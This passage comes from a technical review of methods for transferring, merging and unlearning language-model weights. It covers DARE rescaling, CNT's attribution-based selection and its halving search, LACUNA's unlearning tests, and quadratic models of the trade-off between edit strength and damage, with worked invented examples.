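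The reason is that a unit adds up many small contributions. If ten changed weights each add 0.1 to a unit's output, the total change is 1. Keeping any one of them and multiplying it by 10 gives the same total. More generally, let Δwⱼ be the change in weight j and xⱼ its input, and let mⱼ be 1 if DARE keeps that change and 0 if not. The unit's output then changes by

Σ mⱼ Δwⱼ xⱼ / (1 − p)

Since mⱼ is 1 with probability 1 − p, the average of this over all random choices is Σ Δwⱼ xⱼ, the full effect of fine-tuning. A single random choice misses the average by a typical amount of

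√(p / (1 − p)) × √(Σ (Δwⱼ xⱼ)²)

If 4,096 inputs contribute equally, this error is about 5% of the total change when DARE drops 90% of the entries, and 16% when it drops 99%. Real contributions partly cancel, which makes the relative error larger. The error shrinks as the number of inputs grows, which may be one reason larger models tolerate more dropping. The 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of the mathematics model failed at 99%.

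The error also grows with the size of the changes. Yu and colleagues tested a coding model derived from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with a lot of further training on code. Most of the model's weights were within 0.0002 of Code Llama's, but they often differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues dropped 10% of the differences from Llama 2, the model's score on a coding test fell from 63.4% to zero.

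Keeping the largest changes usually worked worse than keeping a random selection and rescaling it. Rescaling the largest changes worked even worse. With 70% of the entries dropped, a 7-billion-weight model's score on GSM8K fell from 46.7% to 0.4%. The largest changes already make up a disproportionate share of the total change, so multiplying them overshoots that total.

DARE makes it harder to conclude that a set of weights stores a skill just because transferring those weights is enough to transfer the skill. If almost any random tenth of a task vector is enough, then two tenths with no weights in common can both work, and the success of one doesn't show that the skill is stored there rather than in the other. Yu and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the base model already had, as s does in the example above. One of their reasons is that zeroing 10% of a fine-tuned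 model's complete weights, rather than 10% of the changes fine-tuning made, ruins the model. This is weak evidence, because the model needs its base weights for everything it does, including any skill that fine-tuning did add.

The error in the calculation above is larger for very small masks. At CNT's rate of 0.023%, a row of 4,096 weights would keep fewer than one changed weight on average, and the error would be as large as the whole change. CNT also copies weights without rescaling them, so a random selection of that size would deliver only about 0.023% of the difference between the models. The same reasoning applies to the 0.01% masks that Panigrahi and colleagues trained. When such a small subset works, its success must depend on which weights are in it, but that doesn't mean the capability is stored in those weights.

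### Personal data in known weights

The best controlled test of storage places information in known individual weights, then checks whether it comes back after unlearning. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) continued training two open models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group a different 5% of weights, drawn at random from most of the model. Text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. With 1% or 2% per group, the models didn't memorise enough. Three groups were to be forgotten and three remembered.

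They measured how well an unlearning method targeted the right weights by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random weight inside the true location shows more sign of editing than a random weight outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. They calculated the score in several ways, for example from the size of each weight's change or from whether the change reversed the original training, and reported each method's highest score.

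AlphaEdit rewrites feed-forward matrices in a few early and middle layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to edit. SimNPO trains a model away from the unwanted answers without trying to locate them. OracleGrad is given the true location and changes only the weights there, raising the error on the details to forget and lowering it on those to keep. The table gives the results for email addresses. "Still correct" is the share of an answer's tokens (word pieces) that the model still gets right.

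| Method | Model | Location score | To forget, still correct | To keep, still correct | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1B | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 1B | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 1B | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1B | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 7B | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 7B | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
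| SimNPO | 7B | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 7B | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

None of the ordinary methods found the right weights, yet some made the models forget most of the addresses. In the 7B model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad at making the model forget the target addresses, even though its location score was no better than chance. MemFlex also did more harm than the table shows, because the model still ranked the right tokens first in the answers it was meant to keep, but the probability it gave those answers had fallen to almost zero.

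Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details. They briefly fine-tuned each edited model on questions about other invented people, then prompted it 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details appeared at least once. A large share of the forgotten email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. The pattern was less clear for other details. SimNPO and OracleGrad prevented recovery equally well for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, and in the 7B model no phone numbers came back after MemFlex.

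These results suggest that changing the right weights makes it more likely that information is erased rather than suppressed, but they don't prove it, because OracleGrad had no control that applied the same simple training to a random set of weights of the same size. Lee and colleagues ran that comparison and found no difference in the outputs, but they didn't try to recover the answers. An experiment that made the comparison and also tried to recover the answers would settle much of the disagreement.

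Some methods are also at a disadvantage because the true weights are spread at random through every matrix, so choosing whole layers or modules can't isolate them. AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored no better when Boglioni and colleagues looked only inside the modules that these methods had edited. But real training probably doesn't scatter information quite so evenly, so a method that scores low here might still find a naturally learned capability.

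*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence for knowledge that models learned in ordinary training. It identified sets of weights that seemed to encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these weights, but directly disabling them removed the knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts. The true location of the knowledge was unknown, so the result depends on the method used to find the weights.

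### When the location doesn't predict the better edit

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the third claim separately from the second. They put invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B either through the model's own weights or through LoRA, a set of small extra matrices added to the existing ones. A scoring method then located each fact almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.981.

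Next, they unlearned 36 facts by each route, using the same number of training steps and about 6 million adjustable weights. They scored each result by how much the model forgot, minus the damage to other abilities. Unlearning through LoRA scored better for 35 of the 36 facts. The place where a fact was stored matched the better route for only 17, about what chance would give, so knowing the location didn't help. Hase and colleagues similarly found that the choice of layer matters far more than where a fact seems to be stored.

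The experiment compares two different kinds of weights, so it doesn't show that the location is useless for choosing among weights of the same kind. Qian and colleagues also have some evidence on that, from tests in which the methods chose columns of feed-forward matrices. On questions about invented authors, random columns did better than those chosen by a storage score, by 0.028 with one unlearning method and 0.155 with another. With the 7B model from LACUNA, the storage score did better, by 5.84 to 5.11 with the first method and 1.49 to 1.04 with the second. That lead may have little to do with finding the true weights, because LACUNA's random masks give every column nearly the same share of those weights.

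The best weights to change also depended on the unlearning method. In the tests on invented authors, Qian and colleagues selected equally large sets of weights for two related unlearning methods. Of all the weights selected, only about 14% were in both sets. Of ten ways of selecting weights in the LACUNA model, the one that ranked first with one unlearning method ranked eighth with the other. A set of weights that works well for copying may therefore be a poor choice for further training, and vice versa.

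This is compatible with the LACUNA results. Qian and colleagues scored the model's behaviour straight after unlearning, while in LACUNA, OracleGrad's clearest advantage over SimNPO in forgetting email addresses was that fewer came back later. The location may matter little for changing what a model does, but it probably matters more for removing the information.

### Knowledge and skills

The type of capability may matter as well. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning only the components identified as important for a task with fine-tuning the whole model or an equal number of random components. The random set had the same proportions of attention and feed-forward components as the selected one. When the target was arithmetic and the model also had to keep its general knowledge, both restricted versions beat full fine-tuning, but the selected components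 did no better than the random ones. Changing fewer weights seems to have helped, whichever ones they were.

They then compared unlearning biology knowledge with unlearning induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, such as writing B after "A B … A". Factual knowledge depends mainly on the feed-forward networks and induction mainly on attention. "Forgotten" is the error rate on the target task, and "kept" is the accuracy on an unrelated set of science questions.

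| Components changed | Biology, forgotten | Biology, kept | Induction, forgotten | Induction, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Selected | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Selecting components improved both biology results by about 2 points over choosing them at random, but improved the induction results by only 0.3 and 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which they say changes the attention components that matter for a task much more than the feed-forward ones, so a map of components made beforehand goes out of date faster for skills. The table is consistent with this explanation but supports it only weakly, because it covers one knowledge task and one skill task, and the advantage is only about 2 points even for knowledge.

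Choosing the components from a model that had already finished training on the task worked much better for arithmetic. A transfer is similar, because the donor has finished training and a path score uses both models. An outdated map of the components is therefore less of a problem for plain copying than for unlearning by training, though it could become one if someone fine-tunes the recipient after the copy.

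### Controls for a transfer experiment

A transfer experiment can test whether the choice of weights mattered by comparing the edit with three other edits. These comparisons test whether the selected weights are sufficient for the capability. A claim that those weights store the capability needs further evidence, such as attempts to restore it after removal. *LACUNA* and the protocol of *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) both include such attempts.

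The simplest control copies an equal number of randomly chosen weights from the same donor. These should come from the same kinds of matrices, in the same proportions, as the selected weights, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and researchers should repeat the draw several times. Zhao and colleagues use random selection as one of their baselines for CNT's deletions. This control is easy to beat at very low transfer rates, because copying so few random weights hardly changes the recipient.

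A stricter control also matches the size of the change. Attribution scores include the weight difference as a factor, so weights that differ a lot between the models tend to score higher. If the selected weights differ ten times as much as typical ones, copying the same number of random weights changes the recipient only a tenth as much. Researchers can instead pair each selected weight with an unselected one from the same matrix that has a similar difference. If too few unselected weights have large differences, they can copy more weights with smaller differences until the sum of squared differences is equal. Xie and colleagues used an even stricter control when they compared their selection with the filters that differed most.

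In the third control, researchers enlarge a random subset of weights until editing it lowers scores on other abilities as much as editing the selected subset does, then compare the two edits' effects on the target capability. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they compared methods at 95% of the original usefulness. The invented results below are for an edit meant to stop a model from rhyming.

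| Edit | Weights copied | Prompts answered in rhyme | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% | 65.0 |
| Selected weights | 100,000 | 10% | 63.0 |
| Random, equal number | 100,000 | 90% | 65.0 |
| Random, equal size of change | 100,000 | 80% | 64.6 |
| Random, equal damage | 4 million | 50% | 63.0 |

Editing the selected weights lowers rhyming by 80 points, and the whole drop would seem specific to those weights if the equal-number control were the only one. But random weights that change by the same amount produce 10 points of the drop, and a random edit that does the same damage produces 40. The selected weights clearly do something that random ones don't, but up to half of the drop could come from general damage.

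## Choosing how many weights to transfer

Attribution scores rank the weights but don't determine how many to copy. Copying too few may transfer only part of the target capability, while copying too many can bring in unrelated behaviour from the donor. Some researchers fix the number in advance, and others try several numbers and test the edited model each time.

### Percentages, cut-offs and budgets

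Transferring a fixed percentage of weights needs no tests and is common in model merging. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) lists typical settings for merging methods. TIES keeps the 20% of each task vector's entries with the largest changes and averages those that agree in sign, while DARE usually drops 90% of the entries. A percentage that suits one pair of models may not suit another. *AutoMerge* (2026) reports that two methods based on DARE were extremely sensitive to the share of entries kept. For one architecture, no single setting worked well for both tasks being merged.

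A score cut-off copies every weight whose score exceeds a chosen value. For a given set of scores, a cut-off and a percentage are interchangeable, but they give different results when reused on other models. If the new donor is much closer to the recipient, most scores are smaller, so the same cut-off copies fewer weights, while the same percentage copies as many as before.

The best cut-off also depends on the rest of the procedure. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024) describes a method that keeps only the weights used by a minimum number of tasks. When models were merged with task arithmetic, the best minimum was usually two tasks. With TIES it was one, because TIES left more weights that only one task used, and dropping them removed too much.

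A transfer can be limited by its estimated damage instead of by a fixed number of weights. *Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, which can weaken a model's safety training. It estimates how much the weight changes from fine-tuning reduce safety. It then selects the changes that add the most usefulness while keeping the total estimated safety loss under a limit, and adds a correction for the loss that remains. In tests on four datasets, it preserved safety and kept the benefits of fine-tuning on harmless data.

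The same idea would work for a transfer. In this invented example, each weight has one estimate for the target capability and another for everything else:

| Weight | Estimated gain on target | Estimated damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 4 |

Copying A and B, the two weights with the largest gains, gives a total gain of 14 and damage of 6. If the limit on damage is 5, the best choice is A and C, with a gain of 11 and damage of 5. Trying every subset of 8 billion weights is impossible, but choosing weights in order of gain per unit of damage comes close to the best choice when each weight adds only a tiny fraction of the allowed damage. CNT's loss already has one term for target prompts and one for other prompts, so scoring the terms separately would give estimates of each weight's gain and damage. These estimates would still ignore interactions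 between weights, and someone would have to choose the limit on damage.

### One ranking or a quota for each layer

A rule that copies 0.03% of the weights can take the top 0.03% of the whole model or the top 0.03% of each layer. CNT ranks the weights of all layers together, which makes sense only if a given score means the same in every layer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that pruning scores are comparable across layers when they estimate the change in the whole model's loss, but that many pruning methods measure the error within one layer at a time and therefore need a quota for each layer. CNT's path scores are comparable across layers because each is a share of the change in one overall loss.

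Other gradient-based scores can be less suitable for ranking weights across the whole model. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) warns that the size of gradients varies between layers, so a global ranking can select weights mostly from the layers with the largest gradients. The paper rescales the scores in each layer to run from 0 to 1, but a single extreme score would then push the other scores in its layer towards 0. Differences in gradient size are less of a problem for path scores, which don't depend on how the layers are scaled.

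An equal quota can cause problems in small layers. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes how this can ruin a program that detects network intrusions, because its first layer is tiny and cannot lose the same fraction of weights as the others. In Llama 3 8B, each layer-normalisation table has 4,096 weights, so a quota of 0.03% per table would allow only one. He et al. found that most of the weights selected in RoBERTa were in tables of this kind.

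Direct comparisons favour uneven allocation, though not always by much. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compares a global ranking with equal quotas when removing 50% to 90% of the weights from two language models. It measures perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, so lower is better. The global ranking had lower perplexity in all ten comparisons on C4, a collection of web text, but results on Wikipedia text were mixed. With half of LLaMA-2-7B's weights removed, the global ranking's perplexity was 8.20 on C4, compared with 8.30 for equal quotas, and 6.66 on Wikipedia, compared with 6.58. The global ranking also spread the surviving weights more unevenly as their number fell, so the choice of allocation may matter more for CNT, which selects far fewer weights.

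Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, tested a different alternative to equal quotas for merging. Their method, TADrop, sets the share to keep in each matrix from the sizes of its changes:

share kept = median size / 95th-percentile size

If the median change in a matrix is 0.001 and the 95th percentile is 0.005, TADrop keeps the largest 20% of the changes. If the median is 0.003 instead, the changes are more even, and TADrop keeps 60%. An optional step tunes these shares on 32 validation examples per task. The table gives average scores on the merged tasks. The equal and tuned versions kept the same total share of changes, but the untuned version may have kept a different share.

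| Model and merging method | Total share kept | Equal shares | TADrop, untuned | TADrop, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, task arithmetic | 31.5% | 84.3 | 84.9 | 86.7 |
| ViT-L/14, TIES | 30.0% | 84.6 | 85.7 | 86.8 |
| RoBERTa, task arithmetic | 20.7% | 68.5 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| RoBERTa, TIES | 18.7% | 65.6 | 67.5 | 69.6 |

In every row, at least half of the gap between equal and tuned shares appears only after tuning, and the equal shares had no such tuning. So the gap, which Luo and colleagues present as the benefit of adapting to each matrix, may partly come from the tuning itself. *GEM* (2025) also supports unequal shares, since fine-tuning worked better when important layers got more trainable weights than when every layer got the same number. None of these experiments ranked weights by path scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest that adapting the selection to each layer might improve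 CNT, but they have not tested this.

### CNT's halving search

Zhao and colleagues choose the number of weights by trial:

1. Rank all the weights by attribution score, highest first.
2. Copy a fairly large percentage, p₀, from the top of the ranking into the recipient.
3. Test the target capability and general usefulness.
4. If both are good enough, go back to the original recipient, halve the percentage and test again.
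5. At the first failure, stop and use the previous percentage.

After i halvings, the percentage is p₀ × 2⁻ⁱ. Zhao and colleagues do not state the starting percentage, p₀, or the pass marks. In the following invented run, the aim is to add rhyming to a model with 8 billion weights and an MMLU score of 65.0. The edited model must answer at least 90% of the test prompts in rhyme and score at least 64.0 on MMLU.

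| Share copied | Weights copied | Answered in rhyme | MMLU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 97% | 64.2 | Pass |
| 0.5% | 40 million | 97% | 64.4 | Pass |
| 0.25% | 20 million | 96% | 64.6 | Pass |
| 0.125% | 10 million | 95% | 64.7 | Pass |
| 0.063% | 5 million | 94% | 64.8 | Pass |
| 0.031% | 2.5 million | 92% | 64.9 | Pass |
| 0.016% | 1.25 million | 81% | 65.0 | Fail |

The search returns 0.031% of the weights, or 2.5 million. CNT computes the scores only once, so each trial only requires copying weights and running the tests. With 128 contrast pairs, scoring took about an hour on one A800 data-centre graphics card, and the search took about half an hour. If the search needed seven trials, each took roughly four minutes.

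CNT repeatedly halves the percentage and never raises it. Zhao and colleagues call this a binary search, but a binary search keeps a range of possible answers and uses each test to discard half of it. In the example, the smallest number of weights that passes could be anywhere between 1.25 and 2.5 million, so the search finds it only to within a factor of two.

The search also has nothing to return if the starting percentage fails. If copying 1% had lowered MMLU to 63.5, for example, the search would have stopped at once, even though 0.5% might have passed. Checking which test failed would help, because a failure in general usefulness is a reason to copy fewer weights and a weak target capability is a reason to copy more. If both tests fail at the same percentage, no percentage will pass, provided that copying more weights never weakens the target capability or improves general usefulness.

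### Narrowing the range by bisection

A true binary search, or bisection, can take over where CNT's search stops. It starts with the last pass and the first failure and tests the midpoint:

```
low  = 1,250,000     (failed: target capability too weak)
high = 2,500,000     (passed both tests)

while high − low > 100,000:
    middle = (low + high) / 2
    edited = recipient with the top `middle` weights
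             copied from the donor
    if edited passes both tests:
        high = middle
    else:
        low = middle

return high
```

If the smallest number that works is really 1.9 million, the trials go as follows:

| Trial | Weights copied | Result | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.875 million | Fail | 1.875 to 2.5 million |
| 2 | 2.188 million | Pass | 1.875 to 2.188 million |
| 3 | 2.031 million | Pass | 1.875 to 2.031 million |
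| 4 | 1.953 million | Pass | 1.875 to 1.953 million |

At four minutes per trial, this adds about a quarter of an hour and avoids copying about 550,000 weights. Those weights are 0.007% of the model, so leaving them out is unlikely to measurably affect its other abilities. Bisection is more useful when the two ends are far apart, for example when 1% passes, 0.01% fails and nobody has tested anything in between.

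Bisection can also be used without testing a model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* uses it to find the score cut-off that selects a given number of weights when the scores are split across several processors. Each processor counts how many of its scores exceed a trial cut-off and shares only that count. If the total is too high, the cut-off goes up. This always works because raising the cut-off can never select more weights. Bisection based on an edited model's behaviour can fail, because that behaviour isn't guaranteed to change in only one direction as the cut-off rises.

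### When copying more weights makes the result worse

Both searches assume that as the number of copied weights rises, the target capability never gets weaker and general usefulness never improves. This sometimes holds over a limited range. *Stay Unique, Stay Efficient* (2025), a study of merging, reports that keeping a larger share of the weight changes consistently improved accuracy while that share was below half.

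CNT's results contradict this assumption. In the alignment-enhancement experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that as the transfer rate increased, performance on the target rose, peaked, and then flattened or fell. They attribute the plateau or decline to "over-transfer", in which the additional donor weights fit the recipient less well. MMLU scores fell by less than 1% at every rate, so using MMLU to test general capability would hardly have affected the choice of rate.

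Attribution scores can predict such a peak. Suppose five weights have scores of 5, 3, 1, −1 and −2. If the scores simply add up, copying the weights in that order lowers the loss by a total of 5, then 8, 9, 8 and 6, so copying should stop before the scores turn negative. CNT copies well under 1% of the weights, and many more than that probably have positive scores, so interactions between the copied weights are a more likely cause of its peak.

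The next invented example has a peak too. The pass mark is again 90%, and MMLU passes everywhere.

| Share copied | Answered in rhyme | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | Fail |
| 0.5% | 78% | Fail |
| 0.25% | 86% | Fail |
| 0.125% | 92% | Pass |
| 0.063% | 95% | Pass |
| 0.031% | 93% | Pass |
| 0.016% | 85% | Fail |

CNT's halving search fails at 1% and returns nothing. Bisection has no passing value to start from, and a program that treated the failure at 1% as a sign of too few weights would copy even more. If the halving search starts at 0.125% instead, it returns 0.031%, which passes but isn't the peak. Bisection also works from there, because with a single peak all the passing values lie in one unbroken range. If the curve flattened after its peak instead of falling below the pass mark, both searches would work from any starting percentage on the flat part.

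A curve with a dip in the middle is harder to search. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) merged 12 fine-tuned versions of a model with TIES and varied the share of changes kept. Average accuracy on 16 benchmarks was highest when the share was very low or very high, and clearly lower in between. A halving search that started at the high end would stop at the dip and miss the low shares that also work. Transfers may not have the same kind of curve, since merging 12 models is very different from copying weights from one donor, but the result shows that a single peak is not guaranteed.

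A coarse grid is safer when the curve's shape is unknown. Testing 1%, 0.3%, 0.1%, 0.03% and 0.01% takes five trials, fewer than the seven in the first example, and would find two passing values in the second. The grid also shows roughly where the curve rises and falls, so bisection can start from a suitable pair. It can still miss a passing range that fits between two of its values, and removals sometimes collapse suddenly between neighbouring settings. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar grid for its mask threshold, with six values from 0.05 to 0.3.

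### Noise near the pass mark

A test on a limited number of prompts measures a model's accuracy only approximately. If the true accuracy is p and there are n prompts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 95% accuracy on 600 prompts, the size of CNT's test set for alignment enhancement, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points. A rule that allows a one-point drop therefore allows only slightly more than one standard error. If the pass mark is 94%, a model with a true accuracy of 95% fails about 11% of the time.

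The halving search is especially vulnerable to this because it stops at the first failure. If five settings in a row have a true accuracy of 95%, and each trial uses fresh prompts, there is about a 45% chance that at least one of them fails. A failure makes the search stop early and copy more weights than necessary. Using the same prompts in every trial lowers this risk by correlating the results, but an unlucky set of prompts then affects every trial. Bisection has a similar weakness, since one wrong result discards the half of the range that contains the answer.

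MMLU is less noisy because it has far more questions. At a score of 65%, the standard error is 0.4 points. The standard error of the change in score is smaller, since most answers stay the same after a small edit. If the edit turns 1% of the answers from right to wrong and another 1% from wrong to right, it is about 0.12 points. A one-point tolerance is reasonable for MMLU but too tight for the 600 prompts.

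Published differences between thresholds can be as small as the noise. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) compares four thresholds for selecting features in a merging method. Their scores on a coding test ranged from 35.57 to 36.59, and the reported spreads of the individual scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.61. This suggests that the choice of threshold hardly matters within that range, and the choice among many transfer rates near a peak may matter just as little.

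Repeating the search with different prompts shows how much the choice of weights depends on them. *Decoupled Alignment for Robust Plug-and-Play Adaptation* (2024) reports this check for a method that takes weights from a safety-trained donor. The method chooses layers by delta debugging, a software-testing technique that removes parts of a change and keeps each removal that doesn't spoil the result. In three runs with slightly different prompts, the selected layers and the final scores hardly changed.

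### Why the final result needs new prompts

The test used to choose the transfer rate can't also give a fair measure of the result. Suppose eight rates all have a true accuracy of 95%, and the chance errors in their scores are independent. The highest of the eight scores will average about 96.3%, because picking the highest score tends to pick a rate whose chance error was upward. On new prompts, the chosen rate would average 95%. CNT chooses the last rate that passes instead of the one with the highest score, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because a rate can still pass by luck.

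A fair procedure therefore needs separate prompts for scoring the weights, choosing the rate and reporting the result. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* chooses its threshold on validation data, but Zhao and colleagues describe no separate validation set for their search. The resulting bias is probably a point or two at most, which is small compared with their main result, an accuracy gain of around 40 points from the addition. It could still affect comparisons between transfer rates whose accuracies differ by a point.

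Hitit and colleagues chose a share of 10% for TIES using the same benchmarks on which they reported its results. Reusing the benchmarks should have made TIES look better than it was, yet the merged models scored about the same as the base model, so the reuse doesn't weaken their conclusion that TIES brought little benefit.

Splitting an existing test set makes the results on each part noisier. Using 300 of the 600 prompts for the search and 300 for the final result raises the standard error at 95% accuracy from 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. For a capability such as rhyming, which a program can check automatically, writing more prompts is better than splitting the set.

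## How the strength of an edit trades against damage to other abilities

CNT's search varies how many weights take the donor's values. An experimenter can also vary how far each weight moves. Strengthening an edit in either way usually does more damage to abilities other than the target.

### Number of weights and distance moved

A scaling factor, α, sets the distance in the replacement formula:

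new weights = r + α × m × (d − r)

At α = 1, each chosen weight takes the donor's value, as in CNT. A fraction interpolates, leaving the weight part of the way to the donor. A value above 1 extrapolates past the donor, and a negative value moves away from it. In the earlier four-weight example, the second weight was 0.3 in the recipient and −1.2 in the donor:

| α | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
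| New weight | 1.05 | 0.3 | −0.45 | −1.2 | −1.95 |

The two controls have different effects, even when the average change per weight is about the same. If one edit moves every weight 2% of the way to the donor and another copies a random 2% of the weights in full, the second moves the model roughly seven times as far. This is because straight-line distance depends on squared changes, so the first edit covers 0.02 of the distance between the models and the second covers √0.02, or about 0.14.

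Adding the full weight difference between the donor and the recipient, scaled by a small factor α, is a gentler edit than transferring only the weights selected by a mask. However, it brings in a little of everything that distinguishes the donor, while a well-chosen mask can leave out changes unrelated to the target capability. If α is very small, rounding can also erase the changes.

### A quadratic model of gain and damage

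Hou, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Transfer Mechanism in Heterogeneous MLLM Fusion*, derive a simple formula for the effect of α. Let Δ be the masked weight difference, g the gradient of the loss at the recipient, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. For small α, the loss is approximately

L(r + αΔ) ≈ L(r) + α g·Δ + ½α² ΔᵀHΔ

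The gain is the fall in the loss. Writing A for −g·Δ and I for ΔᵀHΔ gives

gain ≈ αA − ½α²I

A is the sum of the chosen weights' first-order attribution scores, and I is the curvature along the line to the donor. Hou and colleagues interpret a positive I as interference, for example from weights that don't correspond properly. The benefit grows in proportion to the edit strength α, while the interference grows in proportion to α². If A and I are both positive, the slope of the gain, A − αI, reaches zero at α = A/I, which is the best strength. At twice that strength, the gain falls back to zero.

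The formula is accurate only near the recipient's weights. In the earlier two-weight example, with loss (1 − ab)², A is 0 and I is −4, so the predicted gain is 2α². The true gain is 2α² − α⁴. At α = 0.1 the predicted and true gains agree to within 1%, but at α = 1 the predicted gain is 2 and the true gain is 1.

The same formula works for an ability outside the target, with its own values A′ and I′:

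collateral loss ≈ −αA′ + ½α²I′

If the edit direction is unrelated to that ability, A′ is close to 0 and only the squared term remains. Using half the best strength then keeps three quarters of the target gain and causes only a quarter of the collateral loss. If the acceptable collateral loss is δ, the largest allowed α is √(2δ/I′), so doubling δ allows an edit only 41% stronger.

When KL divergence from the recipient measures collateral loss, A′ is 0, because the divergence is at its minimum before the edit. On a benchmark, A′ can be positive, which means that a weak edit also helps the other ability, or negative, which means that damage begins at once, in proportion to α.

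### Testing the model on Qwen3-VL

Hou and colleagues tested small values of α on Qwen3-VL, an open family of models that read both images and text. They moved the weights of smaller models slightly towards those of larger ones. Because the weight matrices differ in shape, they cut off the larger model's extra rows and columns, took whole attention heads at even intervals, and paired the smaller model's layers with the larger one's first layers, without matching units by function at any step.

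The table gives the results of moving a model with 4 billion weights towards one with 32 billion. High-level reasoning is the average of five benchmarks, including visual puzzles and mathematics with diagrams. Perception is the average of five others, including reading text and charts. The untouched model scored 32.22 on high-level reasoning and 75.12 on perception. The "formula" columns use values of A and I fitted to the results at 0.02 and 0.04.

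| α | Reasoning, score | Reasoning, change | Reasoning, formula | Perception, score | Perception, change | Perception, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32.54 | +0.3 | +1.3 | 75.24 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.02 | 34.10 | +1.9 | (fitted) | 74.96 | −0.2 | (fitted) |
| 0.04 | 33.44 | +1.2 | (fitted) | 73.65 | −1.5 | (fitted) |
| 0.06 | 32.00 | −0.2 | −2.0 | 72.53 | −2.6 | −3.9 |
| 0.08 | 31.50 | −0.7 | −7.7 | 68.94 | −6.2 | −7.5 |

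For reasoning, the two fitted points give these equations:

0.02A − 0.0002I = 1.88
0.04A − 0.0008I = 1.22

The solution is A = 157.5 and I = 6,350, so the best α is about 0.025. The formula correctly predicts that reasoning improves and then declines, while damage to perception accelerates. But its predictions for reasoning beyond the fitted points are far too pessimistic. At α = 0.08, the predicted loss is more than ten times the observed loss.

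The formula also fails at α = 0.01, where it should be most accurate. If I is positive, half the strength must produce at least half the gain, or 0.9 points here, but the observed gain was 0.3. Noise in the benchmark averages may explain the gap. The formula also describes loss, while the table reports accuracy, which need not change in proportion to loss. The quadratic, fitted to two noisy averages, is a reasonable guide to which strengths to try, but not to how much damage a stronger edit will do.

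At much greater strengths the curve has to flatten, because scores can't fall below zero. When Hou and colleagues moved a 2-billion-weight model 16% of the way towards one with 8 billion, its perception score fell from 65.99 to 19.74, and at 32% it was 0. Its reasoning score fell from 24.96 to 8.12 at 16%, then stayed about the same at 32%, at 8.73. A full copy would presumably be useless for this pair, but between a model and its fine-tuned version, copying everything at α = 1 produces a working model. A range of strengths that works for one pair of models can therefore fail for another.

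Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, observed similar flattening with three kinds of edit to a single layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how strongly each model preferred an answer with the target trait to one with the opposite trait. As the edit grew stronger, this preference, measured in log-odds, at first rose almost linearly and then levelled off. The models' ability to give any sensible answer was highest with almost no edit, declined with stronger edits, and also levelled off.

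Xu and colleagues describe the decline with a curve that is nearly quadratic around its peak and flatter further out. They propose that the decline happens because strong edits push activations outside the range the model learned to handle. The curve fits most of their data closely, but it has eight or nine adjustable parameters, so the fit only weakly supports this explanation.

### How much of the gain is real

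Hou and colleagues' main results use the best of the five strengths for each benchmark separately, so no single edited model achieves the reported averages. The fixed-strength results allow a stricter comparison because they use the same α for all five reasoning benchmarks.

| Larger and smaller model | Reasoning gain, best α for each benchmark | Reasoning gain, best single α |
|---|---|---|
| 4B to 2B | +2.78 | +0.48 |
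| 8B to 2B | +3.10 | +1.70 |
| 32B to 4B | +2.12 | +1.88 |
| 32B to 8B | +1.04 | +0.56 |

The 32B-to-4B pair is presented as representative, but it has the largest gain at a single strength. Even the right-hand column slightly overstates the results, because it reports the best of five values, selected using the test data.

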